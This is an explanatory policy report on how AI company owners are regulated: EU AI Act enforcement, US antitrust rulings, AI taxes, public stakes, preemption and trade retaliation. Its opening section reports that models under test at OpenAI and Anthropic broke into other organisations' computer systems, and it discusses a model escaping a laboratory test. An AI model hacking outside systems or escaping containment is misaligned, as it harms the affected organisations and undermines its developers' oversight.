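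The AI Office can move from dialogue to formal requests, as it did with OpenAI and Anthropic. In the summer of 2026, models the two companies were testing broke into other organisations' computer systems. The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* reports that both companies told the Commission before they told the public. They also handed over documents voluntarily. The AI Office considered the documents insufficient and sent both companies formal requests, according to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026), which relies on Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). On October 9, the Act's scientific panel held a special meeting about loss of control over models.

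On December 4, Bloomberg cited unnamed people familiar with the matter in reporting that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic that month or in January. A spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had sent requests and was assessing the replies. Two days later, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) described the proceedings as still in preparation.

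Opening proceedings could lead to a fine, but the Commission could also close the case without finding a breach. Its record under the Digital Services Act, which governs how online platforms handle illegal content and other risks, suggests that a decision would take time. The Commission opened a case against X in December 2023 and fined the company €120 million in December 2025. If an AI case began in January 2027 and took as long, it would end around December 2028, when the models involved would be long out of date. Christoph argues that the early Digital Services Act cases still had an effect, because platforms started taking compliance more seriously once they saw the Commission asking questions.

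### Models that are still in testing

The OpenAI and Anthropic cases may depend on whether the Act applies to a model before its release. Article 2 exempts research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market. Constantin reports that lawyers doubt whether the AI Office can act, because both incidents happened during tests.

Bloomberg's sources suggested that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. The Act gives this view some support. Article 55 requires companies to assess systemic risks that may come from a model's development as well as its sale and use, which would make little sense if their duties began only at release. The Commission's 2025 guidelines also treat a model's life as starting with its main training run, though they don't bind the courts.

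*EU AI Act Research Exemptions Under Scrutiny* explains that the exemption doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions. The Commission could try to apply this exception to a model that escapes from a laboratory test. But a court might not agree, because the Act defines real-world testing as a temporary trial of a system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory, and nobody planned a trial outside the laboratory for the escaped model.

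The Commission would have a stronger case if the company was already selling one of the models or later released it, because it could then treat the incident as evidence that the company had assessed that model badly. It would be much harder to apply the Act to a model that the company never releases. If the courts read the exemption broadly, an owner could keep its most capable model for its own staff and do risky work with it, and the Act's duties might never apply.

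### What changed in 2026

While the AI Office was preparing to enforce the rules for model makers, the EU postponed many of the rules for high-risk systems. The regulation that delayed them took effect on July 27, 2026, six days before they were due to start.

| Rules | Original start | Start after the amendments |
|---|---|---|
| Duties of general-purpose model makers | August 2, 2025 | Unchanged |
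| Commission's power to fine model makers | August 2, 2026 | Unchanged |
| Telling users about chatbots and deepfakes | August 2, 2026 | Unchanged |
| Machine-readable marks on AI-generated content | August 2, 2026 | December 2, 2026, for systems already on sale |
| High-risk uses, such as hiring, credit and policing | August 2, 2026 | December 2, 2027 |
| High-risk AI in products such as medical devices, toys and lifts | August 2, 2027 | August 2, 2028 |
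| Bans on AI systems that make sexual images of people without consent, or child sexual abuse material | None | December 2, 2026 |

The delay can have lasting effects because a high-risk system that goes on sale before the new date stays outside the rules until its maker significantly changes its design. This gives companies some reason to launch early and then change the design as little as possible. Systems for public authorities are an exception and must comply by August 2030.

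The amendments also softened the duty to train staff in using AI and moved machinery from the Act's main requirements to the EU's machinery law. Disagreement over such product rules had delayed the negotiations, which were supposed to finish in April, according to Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

But the amendments gave the AI Office more power over the owners. It is now the only regulator for most systems whose maker also built the underlying model, and for AI built into a very large online platform or search engine. In these cases it can enter a company's premises in the EU, copy its records and question its staff. It can also impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover, which for OpenAI would be about $5.5 million a day based on its third-quarter turnover. The Act's article on fines for model makers contains no daily penalty, so the AI Office could put more continuous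 pressure on OpenAI over ChatGPT than over the model inside it.

In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral, lobbied for a two-year pause in the rules for both high-risk systems and general-purpose models. The chief executives of Siemens and SAP wanted a wider rewrite. American technology companies and the US government also pressed for lighter rules. More than 100 civil-society groups urged the Commission not to weaken the EU's digital laws.

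Critics of the delay see it as a retreat under that pressure. The Regulation gives a more practical reason: the technical standards that companies needed for compliance were late, as were the national authorities meant to supervise them. The standards bodies had missed their original deadline of April 2025 before the business leaders wrote their letter, so the problem was real. But industry may have contributed to the delay in the standards. Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against business lobbying, found that just over half the members of the main standards committee worked for companies or consultancies.

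The Commission first proposed tying the start of the high-risk rules to the availability of standards. The final law sets fixed dates instead, Legal 500 notes, so a slow standards committee can't postpone the rules again by itself. The model makers, who include the richest companies with an interest in the Act, got no delay in their own duties. This counts against the idea that the EU simply gave way to whoever had the most money, although those duties had already begun when the Commission proposed the amendments and would have been harder to withdraw. The weaker training duty, however, was a concession to companies that complained about the burden, not a response to late standards.

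A third group of critics wanted more change. *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Raposo, 2026) argues that the Act requires too much of high-risk systems and that the amendments are "more cosmetic than real". If that is right, companies will ask for another delay in 2027.

### What the owners have lost

The AI Act mainly restricts what owners can do. Companies have to answer the AI Office's questions and, if it insists, open their models to its evaluators. They must also publish a summary of their training data, which many had preferred to keep secret. The Act requires risk assessments too, but their effect is less certain because, as with California's law, most large developers had already promised something similar. Nobody has yet shown that the Act stopped or delayed a particular model.

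The Act doesn't limit what a company may earn. Compliance costs are small for companies of this size, and a withdrawal order would threaten profit much more than a fine would. Suppose a company with $40 billion in yearly revenue makes a fifth of it in the EU. Losing that market would cost it $8 billion in sales a year, compared with a maximum fine of $1.2 billion. But a withdrawal would also hurt European businesses that depended on the model, and they would probably complain loudly. Virkkunen said in July that models with strong cyber capabilities must be safe and that Europeans must have access to them. If the Commission wants both, it will hesitate before ordering a withdrawal.

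Nothing in the Act affects who controls a company. If the Commission withdrew a model from the whole EU market, the founders would keep their votes and could still develop and sell it elsewhere.

The Act could either increase or reduce the companies' political influence. Companies took part in the consultations on the code of practice and now talk regularly with the officials who enforce the Act, which gives them chances to shape how the AI Office sees the risks. If the officials also need the companies' help to understand the models, this could lead to regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees. But the AI Office's power to examine models directly makes it less dependent on what the companies tell it. The confidential whistleblower tool described by AP does too, because it lets employees contact the office without going through their employer.

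## Antitrust, taxes and public shareholdings

The EU's rules mostly limit what AI owners may do, while antitrust law, taxes and public shareholdings target their profits and, in some versions, their control. American antitrust enforcers have made the most progress, beating Google in court twice since 2024, but no judge has agreed to break the company up.

### Google's search monopoly

Under the Sherman Act, which the government used to break up Standard Oil, a company may have a monopoly but may not gain or keep it by shutting out rivals. If the government wins a case under the act, a judge can order the company to change its conduct or, more rarely, to sell part of its business.

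In August 2024 Judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had illegally kept its search monopoly by paying Apple, Samsung and others to make its search engine the default. Nylen reports in *Google to appeal U.S. court ruling of illegal monopoly in search* that these deals cost Google more than $20 billion a year. About half of all American searches went through the defaults they covered. A search engine improves by learning which results people click on, so rivals with few users had little chance of catching up.

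The Justice Department asked Mehta to make Google sell its Chrome browser and stop paying to be the default. In the US District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2025), he refused both requests because Google had not used Chrome to impose the illegal restrictions and a ban on payments could cripple some of the companies that receive them. Google can still pay to be the default, but it can't demand exclusivity or tie the payments to a term of more than a year. The same limits apply to its AI app, Gemini. For six years, Google must also give qualified competitors some of its data on web pages and users' clicks, and sell them search results and advertisements.

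Apple's Eddy Cue testified that Google searches in the Safari browser had fallen for the first time in 22 years, probably because of AI, and that only AI companies had a real chance of replacing Google as Safari's default. Mehta therefore rewrote the judgment's definition of a competitor so that OpenAI, Anthropic and Perplexity could receive Google's data. But he found that AI had not yet weakened Google's dominance of search. Microsoft had added AI to Bing without persuading any new distributor to make it the default, and Neeva, a search engine built on AI, had closed for lack of users. He wrote that judges asked to "gaze into a crystal ball" should act with humility, because AI had made the market's future so uncertain.

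The order took effect on February 3, 2026, but rivals were still waiting for the data in May. A technical committee had not settled the licence terms, the privacy safeguards or the test for who qualifies, according to MacRumors' *Google Appeals Antitrust Ruling, Says Apple Chose Its Search Engine* (2026). At a hearing on October 30, almost nine months into the order's six-year term, Mehta expressed concern about delays in the preparations (Koenig, *Google Search Judge 'Increasingly Concerned' By Fix Delays*, 2026).

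Google wants the appeals court to throw out the whole ruling or at least exclude AI companies from the data sharing, arguing that these companies are already succeeding without it. The Justice Department and most of the states in the case have appealed for tougher remedies. In October the states asked for a ban on default payments, arguing that Google could otherwise use the proceeds of its past misconduct to buy future defaults (Dreid, 2026, *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying To Be Default*). The court will hear the appeals in January 2027 (Perlman, 2026, *DC Circ. Tees Up Google, Meta Cases For January Arguments*).

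### Google's advertising business

The second Google case concerns the software that sells advertising space on other companies' websites. A publisher uses an ad server to choose which advertisement to show and an exchange to auction the space. Google owns the dominant ad server and the dominant exchange, and in April 2025 Judge Leonie Brinkema ruled that it had illegally tied the two.

In September 2026 Brinkema refused to make Google sell the exchange. According to National Law Review's *Court Declines to Order AdX Divestiture in Google Ad Tech Case*, she applied a test from the 2001 Microsoft case, under which a break-up requires a "significant causal connection" between the illegal conduct and the monopoly. Google also owed its position to lawful advantages, including years of investment and the advertisers it attracts through its search engine. The government had also not named a viable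 buyer, and moving software on this scale to a new owner has taken other companies five to eight years. Google can comply with rules on its conduct within 15 months.

Those rules require Google to send its exchange's bids to rival ad servers on equal terms and let publishers set different minimum prices for different exchanges. The government's expert estimated that the change to minimum prices alone would reduce Google's commission from 20% to about 16.6%, which would cut the exchange's commission income by about 17% if the volume of sales stayed the same. Brinkema rejected a much harsher proposal that would have required Google to pay half its net revenue from the two products into a fund.

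The Department of Justice (2026) called the outcome "substantial relief" and noted that Google's executives had offered new concessions during the trial. Montoya (2026) argues in *A Deep Dive into the Antitrust Remedies that Spared Google's Ad Tech* that the two Google rulings together change very little for its monopolies. By the expert's estimate, one part of Google's business would lose noticeably, but that estimate is still untested. In mid-November the two sides were still working out the final judgment, and Google planned to appeal the underlying ruling, according to Digiday's *Ad Tech Briefing*.

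### The case against Meta

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) sued Meta in 2020 to undo its purchases of Instagram and WhatsApp, and lost in November 2025. The FTC argued that Meta had a monopoly over apps for keeping up with friends, and that its only rivals in that market were Snapchat and a small network called MeWe.

Judge James Boasberg found that this market no longer existed. The US District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2025) in the Meta case reports that Americans spent only 17% of their Facebook time and 7% of their Instagram time looking at content from friends. They spent most of their time on videos, largely short ones from strangers, recommended by an AI algorithm. TikTok and YouTube offer nearly the same thing. The court also examined what people used instead when an app became unavailable, as in Meta's 2021 outage and India's ban on TikTok. It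 concluded that TikTok and YouTube belong in the same market, which left Meta's share too small for a monopoly.

The FTC argues on appeal that Boasberg should have asked whether Meta had a monopoly when the agency sued, not when the case came to trial (Koenig (2026), in *FTC Tells DC Circ. That Meta Monopoly Judge Botched Timing*). The appeals court will hear that case in January too. The ruling could matter a great deal for AI. If the government has to prove a monopoly at the time of trial, a company in a fast-changing industry can win just because its market has changed since the suit was filed. The Meta case took five years to reach a judgment, which is longer than ChatGPT had existed by December 2026.

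Law360's *Keeping Google Ad Tech Biz Intact 'Not A Close Call'* reports that the government has failed in all three of its attempts to break up large technology companies, with trials against Amazon and Apple still to come. Even if the government wins, the owners might remain as rich as before, as Standard Oil's owners did after its breakup.

### Investments in AI companies

Antitrust enforcers have also looked at the large technology companies' stakes in AI developers, but they haven't undone any of the main ones. In January 2024 the FTC opened an inquiry into Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. Its staff reported a year later that such deals could require a developer to spend much of the money on the investor's cloud services, and could give the investor confidential information about the developer. Britain's competition authority examined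 the same three partnerships and concluded that it couldn't review them as mergers.

In November 2024 the Justice Department proposed making Google sell its stake in Anthropic as part of the search case. Four months later it dropped that proposal and asked only for advance notice of new AI investments. Judge Mehta refused that too, because the investments had nothing to do with the conduct he had found illegal. A judge in an antitrust case can remedy only the violation found in that case, so addressing concentrated ownership of AI would require a separate case or a new law.

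### What a government could tax

A government can tax an owner without proving that the owner broke the law, but it needs a tax base, meaning something to measure and tax. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (Faivre and Cen, 2026) reviews several possible bases for AI. Owners can shrink each of them.

| Tax base | Who pays first | How the base can shrink |
|---|---|---|
| Profits | Profitable companies, such as Nvidia and Alphabet | Companies book income in low-tax countries |
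| Compute, or the electricity it uses | Developers and data-centre operators, even at a loss | Companies move computing elsewhere, or argue that it isn't for AI |
| Model usage | Developers, who may pass the cost to customers | Developers under-report usage, or customers run their own models |
| Capital gains | Founders and investors who sell shares | Owners keep their shares and borrow against them |

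Nvidia would immediately pay more under a higher tax on profits, but OpenAI would pay nothing while it makes losses. OpenAI would have to pay a tax on compute straight away. Electricity is a convenient measure of compute because utilities already meter it, and Virginia's lawmakers have approved what Faivre and Cen believe is the first American tax tied directly to data centres' electricity use. But meter readings don't show whether a data centre is training a model or storing photographs. A company that reserves 100 megawatts and uses 60 would pay for 60 under a tax on use and 100 under a tax on reserved capacity, so taxing reserved capacity would discourage it from reserving power it doesn't need.

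Most of the founders' wealth is in capital gains, which American law taxes only when the owner sells. A founder whose shares have risen from almost nothing to $40 billion owes no tax on that gain while holding them, and can borrow a few hundred million dollars against them to live on. If the founder dies still owning the shares, the heirs can usually sell them without paying income tax on the $40 billion, because the law treats the value at death as the new purchase price. An estate tax may still apply. A government could tax gains every year instead, but it would have to value private companies such as OpenAI and decide what to do when a share price falls.

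### A tax on tokens

*Position* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026) proposes more research on a token tax, a charge on each sale of a model's output. If a customer buys $1 worth of tokens and the rate is 10%, the developer owes the government 10 cents. The customer's country would collect the tax, so a developer couldn't avoid it by moving its headquarters or servers. A country with no AI companies could collect it too.

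The token count is hard to check because only the developer sees everything a model generates, and different models divide the same sentence into different numbers of tokens. Irwin and colleagues want the cloud company that runs the model to verify the count from outside. If that fails, the government would charge a standard rate based on average use for that kind of model, and as a last resort auditors would inspect the model from inside. But Microsoft, Amazon and Google, which run the largest clouds, also own parts of the leading developers, so they would have a financial interest in the companies whose counts they verify. The paper leaves open how to tax customers who download a free model and run it on their own computers, since they buy no tokens.

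A token tax might not cost the owners much. Irwin and colleagues would exempt sales to other businesses, a large part of the market, to avoid discouraging investment. Every developer would face the same tax on the remaining sales. If they all raised their prices from $1 to $1.10, customers would pay most of the tax, and the owners would lose only the sales that the higher price drove away.

### Getting a tax through Congress

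Faivre and Cen point out that American tax bills are easier to pass than most AI regulation because Congress can use budget reconciliation, which needs only a simple majority in the Senate instead of the usual 60 votes. The Democrats elected in November 2026 will have that majority. President Trump could still veto a tax, and Congress would need two-thirds of both houses to override him.

Senator Elizabeth Warren has called for an AI tax that takes account of data centres' energy use, and Senator Mark Kelly has proposed that technology companies pay for a fund for workers and infrastructure. Some AI owners have also endorsed the general idea, which is easier to do before anyone has set a rate. Anthropic's Dario Amodei, for example, has said that taxes may be needed to redistribute the gains if AI displaces many workers.

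### How much the public would have to collect

In *When Do AI Gains Become Broadly Shareable?*, Nayebi (2026) calculates how productive AI would have to become to pay for a large public benefit, such as $12,000 a year for every American adult. That benefit would cost about 11% of GDP.

Call that cost b. Write Θ for the share of AI income that the public captures through taxes or ownership, and c for the share of AI income lost to operating and compliance costs. Write γ for AI's productivity at tasks that machines can do, compared with earlier automation. The benefit is affordable if

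Θ × (1 − c) × k × γ^(1/σ) ≥ b.

Here k combines the model's other quantities, such as the share of tasks that machines can do (42%). The parameter σ, set at 0.66, measures how easily one task can substitute for another. AI income as a share of GDP is k × γ^(1/σ). Solving for γ gives a threshold that falls as Θ rises, steeply at first and then more slowly.

Nayebi sets c at 60% and starts with Θ, the public's share of AI income, at 14.5%, based on the effective rate of American federal corporate tax. AI would then have to be about 5.6 times as productive as earlier automation. If the public's share were a third, 3.2 times would be enough. Nayebi concludes that governments gain most by moving from a low share to a moderate one, and that full nationalisation adds less.

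The same formula gives the AI income each case requires. At today's rate, the public would receive 14.5% of the 40% of AI income left after costs, or 5.8% of the total. Raising 11% of GDP would therefore require AI income equal to 190% of GDP, which is impossible because AI income is part of GDP.

| Share of AI income captured | Productivity needed | AI income needed, as a share of GDP |
|---|---|---|
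| 14.5% | 5.6 times | 190% |
| 33% | 3.2 times | 83% |
| 100% | 1.6 times | 28% |

In this model, better AI could never pay for the $12,000 benefit at today's tax rate, and a one-third share would be enough only if AI produced most of the country's income. A more realistic benefit, costing 5% of GDP, would require AI income of 38% of GDP with a one-third share. The model assumes that people invest the same share of output however much the public takes, which makes high rates look better than they might be in practice.

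Nayebi's model also shows how antitrust and taxes can conflict. A monopoly's extra profits give the government more to tax, so the productivity threshold is lower when few companies share the market. If antitrust enforcers reduced those profits, customers would pay lower prices, but the government would have less money for a public benefit. Nayebi does not treat this as an argument for monopoly, because concentration also leaves governments and users dependent on a few suppliers.

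### Public shares in AI companies

Instead of taxing an AI company every year, a government could own part of it. In 2026, Sam Altman reportedly discussed giving the public a 5% stake. A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders would impose a one-time 50% tax on large AI companies, which they would pay in their own shares to a public fund. On June 5, days after Sanders made the case for public ownership, President Trump said the government might take stakes in companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. "You make them a partnership in this revolution," he told reporters (Lichtenberg, 2026, *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie it might be time*).

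A 5% stake in OpenAI would be worth little per US resident. When investors valued the company at $852 billion earlier in 2026, a stake that size was worth $42.6 billion, or about $125 per resident. At November's valuation of $1.25 trillion, it would be worth about $183. If a fund held the shares and paid out 5% of their value each year, each resident would receive $6 to $9 annually. OpenAI makes losses and pays no dividends, so the fund would have to sell shares to pay that.

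Supporters of a public fund often point to the Alaska Permanent Fund. Since 1976 Alaska's constitution has required the state to save at least a quarter of its royalties from oil and other minerals. The fund invests the money around the world and has paid residents a yearly dividend since 1982, including $1,000 in 2025. It holds more than $80 billion, or over $100,000 per Alaskan. Alaska could build the fund because the state owned the land with the oil and could charge companies for taking it. No government owns the leading AI models, so a government that wanted a similar fund would have to buy shares in AI companies, take them as a tax or bargain for them.

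### Income without votes

A public stake need not give the public any say in running the company. Suppose Meta had to issue enough new shares to make the government half-owner. Mark Zuckerberg's stake would shrink from 13.4% to 6.7%. If the new shares carried no votes, he would still control about 60% of the vote. If they carried one vote each, he would have about 42% and the government about 31%, because his shares carry ten votes each. To transfer control, a law would have to change the voting rules or give the government special shares.

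The government's stake in the chipmaker Intel shows how little control a large holding can bring. In August 2025 the Trump administration acquired 9.9% of Intel for $8.9 billion, using money it had already awarded to the company but not yet paid. It took no seat on the board and agreed to vote with the board on most matters. Taxpayers gained from any rise in the share price, but Intel's directors kept running the company.

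Many similar deals followed. The Cato Institute's *The US Government's Equity Portfolio Hits 40 Companies* counts 40 that the administration had announced or completed, some of them in the AI supply chain. The deals show that a president can acquire shares in private companies without a new law for each one, at least when the companies want public money or goodwill. Sanders's plan to take half of a company would need an act of Congress, and the owners would almost certainly challenge it in court.

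### Whether a shareholder can regulate

The main objection to public shareholdings is that a government that profits from AI companies may regulate them less. Suppose a safety rule would reduce the value of OpenAI by 10%. At the $852 billion valuation, a public fund with 5% of the shares would lose about $4.3 billion, and one with half the shares would lose $42.6 billion. The government already has some of this conflict, because it collects corporate tax on profits. But voters who received a yearly cheque from the fund would notice a fall in the companies' value much more than they notice a fall in tax revenue. In 2016 Alaska's governor, Bill Walker, cut the state's yearly dividend to residents roughly in half to help close a budget deficit. The cut made him deeply unpopular, and two years later he gave up his campaign for re-election.

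The Cato Institute, which opposes the government stakes, also quotes Democratic members of Congress who warn that these holdings give the chosen companies an advantage over competitors. A government that owned part of OpenAI but none of a smaller rival might favor OpenAI when awarding contracts or writing rules.

Supporters answer that shares give the government leverage. Doug Farrar, a former FTC official, said the stakes in the AI supply chain could help a future president "who wants to seriously regulate this industry". A large shareholder can demand information, vote against directors or threaten to sell. However, the government gave up most of its freedom to vote in the Intel deal, and it can already demand information by law. A president could also use leverage over a company to reward political allies, so it isn't the same as public control.

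A public fund could reduce the conflict of interest by gradually selling its AI shares and buying a wide range of others, as Alaska did with its oil money. Residents' dividends would no longer depend on a few AI companies, but the fund would lose whatever influence over those companies its shares had given it.

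## How companies escape a regulator: relocation, preemption and trade retaliation

An owner who can't defeat a tax or safety rule may be able to get a different government to decide the matter. The company can move the affected part of its business abroad, ask a national government to override a state's law (preemption), or ask its home government to punish a foreign government with tariffs.

### The Brussels effect

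Companies can't easily escape EU rules by relocating, because they must still follow those rules to sell in the EU. They often obey them far outside Europe too. In *The Brussels Effect* (2020), the legal scholar Anu Bradford explains that a company may find it cheaper to make one product for the whole world than a separate one for Europe.

For European rules to change what a company does worldwide, the European market must be too large for the company to abandon, and the regulator must be able to enforce rules that are stricter than those elsewhere. The rules must also apply to something the company can't move, such as its European consumers, rather than to something it can, such as its registered headquarters. Finally, the company must find it difficult or expensive to operate differently in Europe than in the rest of the world.

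Leaving the EU would cost Meta roughly $10.8 billion a year in operating profit, assuming that two-thirds of its European revenue comes from the EU and that it earns its overall margin there. In 2024 Meta had revenue of $164.5 billion, including $38.4 billion from Europe, which in its accounts includes Britain and Turkey. Two-thirds of the European figure is $25.6 billion, and Meta's operating margin was 42%. The true loss would probably be larger, because Meta would still have to pay for most of its researchers and data centres.

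The law firm Steptoe assumes that American technology companies spend 2% of their global revenue on complying with the Digital Markets Act and the Digital Services Act, which for Meta would be $3.3 billion. Even if that assumption is right, Meta earns about $7.5 billion a year more by staying in the EU. Compliance would have to cost about 6.5% of Meta's worldwide revenue before it would earn more by leaving. In May 2023 Sam Altman said OpenAI might stop operating in the EU if it could not comply with the AI Act, but two days later he said it had no plans to leave.

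A company that stays in Europe can follow European rules there without applying them elsewhere. Suppose applying a rule worldwide would reduce its profit outside the EU by $2 billion a year, while a separate European version would cost $200 million a year to run. The company will run two versions. Google did this in September 2026, when it redesigned its search results only in Europe.

The AI Act is more likely than rules on search results to have worldwide effects, because training a second model for Europe costs far more than showing Europeans a different results page. If the Act makes a developer test a model for dangerous capabilities, the developer also learns what the same model can do outside Europe.

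### AI products that reached Europe late

Companies can also keep a single product out of the EU while selling everything else there. This is much cheaper than leaving the EU market, because a new product earns no revenue there yet.

| Product | First launch | EU launch | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's Bard chatbot | March 2023 | July 2023 | 4 months |
| Anthropic's Claude chatbot | July 2023 | May 2024 | 10 months |
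| Meta AI assistant | September 2023 | March 2025 | 18 months |
| Apple Intelligence on iPhones | October 2024 | March 2025 | 5 months |
| OpenAI's Sora video generator | December 2024 | February 2025 | Under 3 months |
| Live translation on Apple's AirPods | September 2025 | December 2025 | 3 months |

Companies kept some products out of the EU for longer. Meta's licences for its Llama 3.2 vision models in 2024 and for Llama 4 in 2025 excluded companies based there. Apple's iPhone Mirroring, which lets people use their phone from a Mac, was still unavailable in the EU at the end of 2025.

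Companies often launch new products in a few countries first, so regulation was not the reason for every delay. But Ireland's data protection regulator held up Bard because Google had not answered its questions about privacy. Apple blamed its delays on the Digital Markets Act, which requires some Apple features to work with competitors' products. Mark Meador, an FTC commissioner, used Apple's delays in October 2026 to argue that broad rules and large fines create uncertainty, according to Crowell & Moring's *7th EU Competition Law Conference* (2026).

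A delay can also help the company, because customers may blame the regulator for it. In September 2025 a member of the European Parliament asked the European Commission whether the Digital Markets Act was holding back new features, citing headphone translation as an example. Küsters (2026), in *Making Enforcement Negotiable?*, sees the question as a sign of successful lobbying by the companies. But Apple launched the feature three months later without any change to the Act.

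### What can move and what can't

A finished data centre cannot be moved, and its owner may have promised to pay for power for many years, as Google did in Michigan. A company that orders its staff to move may lose some of them to a rival. In September 2025 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI executives had discussed leaving California if the state blocked the company's restructuring. OpenAI denied planning to leave. Moving probably would not have exempted the company from California's AI law while it still sold there.

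Computing work is easier to move than computers. Chinese developers who could not buy restricted American chips rented time on them in overseas data centres. The US Commerce Department issued a rule against this on November 16, 2026, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

A company can move intellectual property to another country by signing a contract, and the profits move with it. Suppose a company sells a $100 AI subscription in Germany that costs it $40 to provide. Germany taxes the $60 profit at about 30%, or $18. If the German subsidiary pays a $50 licence fee to a sister company that owns the model and is based in a country with no corporate tax, only $10 of profit remains in Germany, and the tax falls to $3.

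Tax law requires the sister companies to charge each other what unrelated companies would. But no unrelated company sells the same model, so officials have no market price for comparison. Thomas Tørsløv, Ludvig Wier and Gabriel Zucman estimate in *The Missing Profits of Nations* (2023) that in 2015 multinational companies shifted to tax havens 36% of the profits they made outside their home countries.

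More than 130 countries agreed in 2021 on a minimum tax of 15% for companies with yearly revenue of at least €750 million. If a company pays less than 15% in one country, its home country can collect the difference, and if the home country doesn't, others can. In the German example, the company would owe $7.50 somewhere on the $50 fee, which would bring its total tax to $10.50. It would still save $7.50 by shifting its profit, half of what it saved before.

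The United States never adopted the global minimum tax of 15%. In 2025 Republicans in Congress proposed an extra tax on investors and companies from countries whose taxes they considered unfair to Americans. They dropped it in June, after the other G7 governments agreed to exempt American-owned groups from the rules that let other countries collect the difference when a company's profits are taxed below the minimum. The wider group of countries accepted the exemption in January 2026. Ireland and other countries can still charge American companies 15% on profits booked there, and the United States has its own minimum tax on foreign profits. But the exemption removed other countries' main way to collect the rest when a tax haven charges less.

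### Preemption in the United States

Valid federal law overrides conflicting state law, so many owners want Congress to set lighter national rules, or at least to stop the states from making their own.

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year moratorium on most state AI laws as part of President Trump's tax and spending bill. Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican, championed it in the Senate, and technology companies and investors lobbied for it. Forty state attorneys general from both parties, 17 Republican governors and many child-safety groups opposed it. A compromise that would have shortened the moratorium to five years collapsed when Senator Marsha Blackburn, the Republican who had negotiated it, withdrew her support. On July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium from the bill. Opposition was weaker than that margin suggests, because Cruz and other supporters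 voted with the majority once they knew they had lost.

Supporters tried again that autumn with the yearly defence bill and failed. On December 11, 2025, Trump signed an executive order that created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court. It also barred states with "onerous" AI laws from some federal broadband money. Alan Butler, who directs the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), replied that a president has no authority to eliminate state laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). An executive order can't repeal a state law, but lawsuits and the loss of federal money can make a state reconsider one.

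Lawsuits may have helped companies escape regulation in Colorado. The state's 2024 AI Act required companies to guard against discrimination by AI systems that help make important decisions about people. Elon Musk's xAI and the Justice Department both sued. In May 2026, before any court had ruled, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement that mainly requires companies to disclose when they use AI. EPIC, a privacy group, said the new law removed "many important safety and testing requirements". But Polis had asked legislators to revise the original law on the day he signed it, so the lawsuits may only have sped up a change he already wanted.

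Connecticut Governor Ned Lamont signed a broad AI bill that the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), which represents large technology companies, had asked him to veto, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). CCIA's main argument is that following many different laws is costly. It counts 131 AI laws enacted by states in 2025 and estimates that federal preemption would improve the federal budget by about $600 billion through 2035. Most of that is extra tax revenue that CCIA expects from faster adoption of AI, so the figure depends heavily on its own assumptions.

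In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard" for AI. The tech industry group CCIA welcomed the request, and the privacy group EPIC opposed it. In June, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan published a draft bill that combined twice-yearly audits of the leading developers with a three-year freeze on state laws about AI development. According to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026), House Democrats objected within hours, and unions and consumer advocates also objected. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that a safety group complained that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

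The FRONTIER Act, the version that Obernolte and Trahan introduced in July, was narrower. It covered only developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations. It would have stopped states from adding new duties for AI developers on risk transparency, outside audits and incident reports.

### From a ceiling to a floor

After Democrats won Congress in November, Trahan published an outline that replaced this limit on state laws with a federal minimum. The federal law would override weaker state laws but leave stronger ones in force.

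If a federal law gave developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, a ceiling would make that deadline apply everywhere. A floor would shorten California's usual 15-day deadline to 72 hours but leave in place its 24-hour deadline for incidents that put lives in immediate danger. Under a floor, companies would still have to follow different rules in different states, which they wanted Congress to end. Courts might also have to decide which law is stronger when a state's law is stricter on one point and more lenient on another.

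By early December 2026 Congress had passed none of these proposals. Obernolte had not agreed to Trahan's changes, and Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that Trahan may go ahead without him. Democrats will have 56 Senate seats, four short of the 60 most bills need, and Trump can veto whatever passes. Some state Republicans also oppose a freeze. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator from Utah, said "Three years is a lifetime in AI" (Keith 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

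Owners may now prefer no federal law to the one they could get. But states can keep passing laws in the meantime, and Democrats will hold 30 of the 50 governorships, six more than before the election.

### The threat after the Google fine

Owners can also ask their home government to pressure a foreign regulator. Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974 lets the US Trade Representative investigate foreign practices and respond with tariffs if it finds them unfair.

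Most of the cost of a retaliatory tariff falls on people outside the dispute. The EU sold the United States about €530 billion of goods in 2024. One extra percentage point of tariff on those goods would cost €5.3 billion a year, about six times the €890 million that the Commission fined Google in July 2026. European exporters and American importers would share that cost, so European carmakers and winemakers would have a reason to ask the Commission to treat Google more leniently.

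On July 24, 2026, the day after the EU fined Google, Trump wrote that he would immediately start a Section 301 investigation and that the penalties would be "entirely reversed". Google said it appreciated the administration's engagement (Mason, *Trump threatens fresh EU tariffs after $1 billion Google antitrust fine*). Earlier that week, 25 members of Congress had asked for an investigation (Corlin and Ruffino, 2026, *US launches trade probe into EU over big tech fines*). The Commission offered to talk but said it would preserve its regulatory "autonomy".

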